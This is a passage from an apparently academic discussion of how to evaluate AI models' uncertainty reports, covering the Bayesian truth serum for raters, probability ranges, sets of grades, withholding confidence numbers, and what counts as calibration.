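Here x_k is the share of respondents who gave answer k, and y_k is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. The sum runs over all possible answers j, and p_j is the respondent's own prediction of the share for answer j. The weight α is positive and equals 1 in the example below. The first term rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The second is a log score for the respondent's predictions, which reaches its maximum of zero when they match every share exactly.

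Suppose a large panel of counsellors says whether it approves of the advice against lending the man's brother money. Beforehand, each of them thinks it equally likely that 80% or 40% of the panel approves. Counsellors treat their own opinion as evidence about their colleagues, so those who approve raise their probability for the 80% case to 2/3 and predict 67% approval. Those who reject the advice lower it to 1/4 and predict 50%. If 80% in fact approve, the scores are:

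| | Approve | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Share who gave this answer | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Geometric mean of the predictions | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Score for the answer | 0.24 | −0.59 |
| Score for the prediction | −0.04 | −0.19 |
| Total | 0.20 | −0.78 |

A counsellor who rejects the advice expects to score higher by saying so, even though 80% approve, because she doesn't know that they do. She thinks it three times as likely that only 40% approve, in which case answering "reject" would score 0.34 and "approve" −0.34. Her expected score for the answer is therefore 0.11 if she is honest and −0.19 if she pretends to approve. A counsellor who approves also does better by being honest (0.05 against −0.28).

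The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The panel must be large enough that one answer hardly affects the shares. All raters must start with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed, and two raters must draw the same conclusion about the rest of the panel if and only if they hold the same opinion. Raters must also want the highest score and expect everyone else to be honest. The condition on shared conclusions could easily fail when raters fall into groups. A counsellor who puts family loyalty first and one who puts financial prudence first may both approve of the advice but expect different shares of the panel to approve.

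Lehmann (2024) reviews the many mechanisms proposed since Prelec's and suggests that simple, intuitive ones may be easier to test and apply. This seems right for ratings of text, since a rater who doesn't understand the formula has no clear reason to respond to it.

Honest raters can still be wrong. People who believe that summer comes when the Earth is closest to the Sun will sincerely reject the correct explanation, and the truth serum would reward that answer if it were more common than people predicted. MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum* project page lists artistic judgements, chess, medical diagnoses and political forecasts among its applications. Researchers can check diagnoses and forecasts against later evidence, but they may have nothing to check artistic judgements against.

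### A range or a set of grades

A model could also report a range instead of a single probability. Philosophers who defend imprecise probabilities, such as Isaac Levi, represent a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions. The range runs from the lowest to the highest probability that those functions assign to a claim.

A range is useful when the number depends on a choice that nobody can justify. In the earlier example, approval of the loan advice ranged from 32% to 68%, depending on the panel's mix of prudence-minded and loyalty-minded raters. If the evaluator considers the mixes that produced those two figures, and every mix in between, defensible, she can report that range. This is more informative than reporting 50%, because it shows how much approval depends on who is judging. She can check the range by recruiting panels with the two mixes at its ends.

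A range of 32% to 68% leaves open only which panel to use, since each panel has a definite approval rate. Its resemblance to Field's treatment of indeterminacy is superficial: the lowest probabilities of approval and rejection are both 0.32, so they add up to only 0.64. Field makes a similar distinction, saying that when a claim is determinate, precise degrees of belief aren't mandatory but aren't misguided either.

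He also points out that the lowest values give only partial information about the set they come from. Suppose a revised version of the advice wins approval from 85% of prudence-minded raters and 25% of loyalty-minded ones, compared with 80% and 20% for the original. The revised version is five points ahead on every panel, but a reader who saw only the ranges could miss this, because 37% to 73% overlaps heavily with the original's 32% to 68%. An evaluator should therefore compare answers panel by panel before reducing the results to ranges.

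For graded work, a model can report a set of defensible grades, such as "3 or 4 out of 5". This resembles a rater's response set, except that it is a claim that those grades are defensible and the others aren't. It doesn't imply that a 3 and a 4 are equally likely. An evaluator can test part of the claim by checking the set for clear errors. For example, if the essay misreports its main source and the rubric caps such essays at 2, the set is wrong.

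A range of 0 to 100% and a set containing every grade are trivial answers that can never be wrong, so an evaluator has to report the width of the ranges and sets as well as how often they are right. If she scores both, she has to decide how much extra width to accept for one fewer error, which depends on what users need.

### Withholding the number

Sometimes a model can best report its uncertainty without a number. Nahum and colleagues argue that the reason for a model's uncertainty should determine what it does. Ambiguity is a reason to ask for clarification or abstain, while missing knowledge is a reason to hedge or use a tool. Clarification and search may not help with a contested value judgement, so the model could explain what the disagreement is about and give confidence levels only for the factual claims.

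Even when a question is ambiguous, a model can state its confidence in an answer as usual if every plausible reading gives that answer. Nahum and colleagues give the example of the tallest building in the world, which may be the same building whether height is measured to the tip or to the highest occupied floor.

An evaluator can test a policy of withholding confidence numbers on a mix of questions with settled answers and questions she has decided in advance to treat as contested. She counts how often the model withholds a number for each kind. She should also include mirrored requests, such as one for an essay in favour of assisted dying and one for an essay against it, because withholding confidence for only one side amounts to taking a position.

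These tests depend on her own list of contested questions, and they can't detect a question she has misclassified. Public disagreement isn't enough to put a question on the list, as the example about summer shows. Withholding can also make calibration look better than it is. If a model withholds its confidence on 200 of 1,000 questions and has an ECE of 0.03 on the rest, that figure applies only to those 800. The model might have been overconfident on the other 200, so she should report the withholding rate next to the ECE.

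### Which results to call calibration

One way to test whether a check measures calibration is to reverse every probability a model gives, so that 0.7 becomes 0.3 and 0.9 becomes 0.1. A calibrated model becomes miscalibrated when reversed, unless it always says 0.5, because answers it now considers 30% likely to be correct are correct 70% of the time. But the reversed model still passes every coherence check above that the original passed. Pairs of probabilities that added up to 1 still do, and so do sets of three that added up to between 1 and 2. Its confidence also varies exactly as much under rewording. Coherence and stability are therefore different properties from calibration, although systematic incoherence can prove that a model is miscalibrated.

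Peer prediction concerns the honesty of raters, so a panel's good result on it is not evidence about the model's confidence. If the model predicts what share of the panel will approve, however, the evaluator can check the predictions by counting approvals, and reversing the predictions would make them less accurate. She can properly call this calibration to the panel's judgements. The same applies to a range whose endpoints refer to particular panels. A range for "the probability that this advice is right" cannot be tested this way, and calling it calibrated would imply that someone had compared it with the truth.
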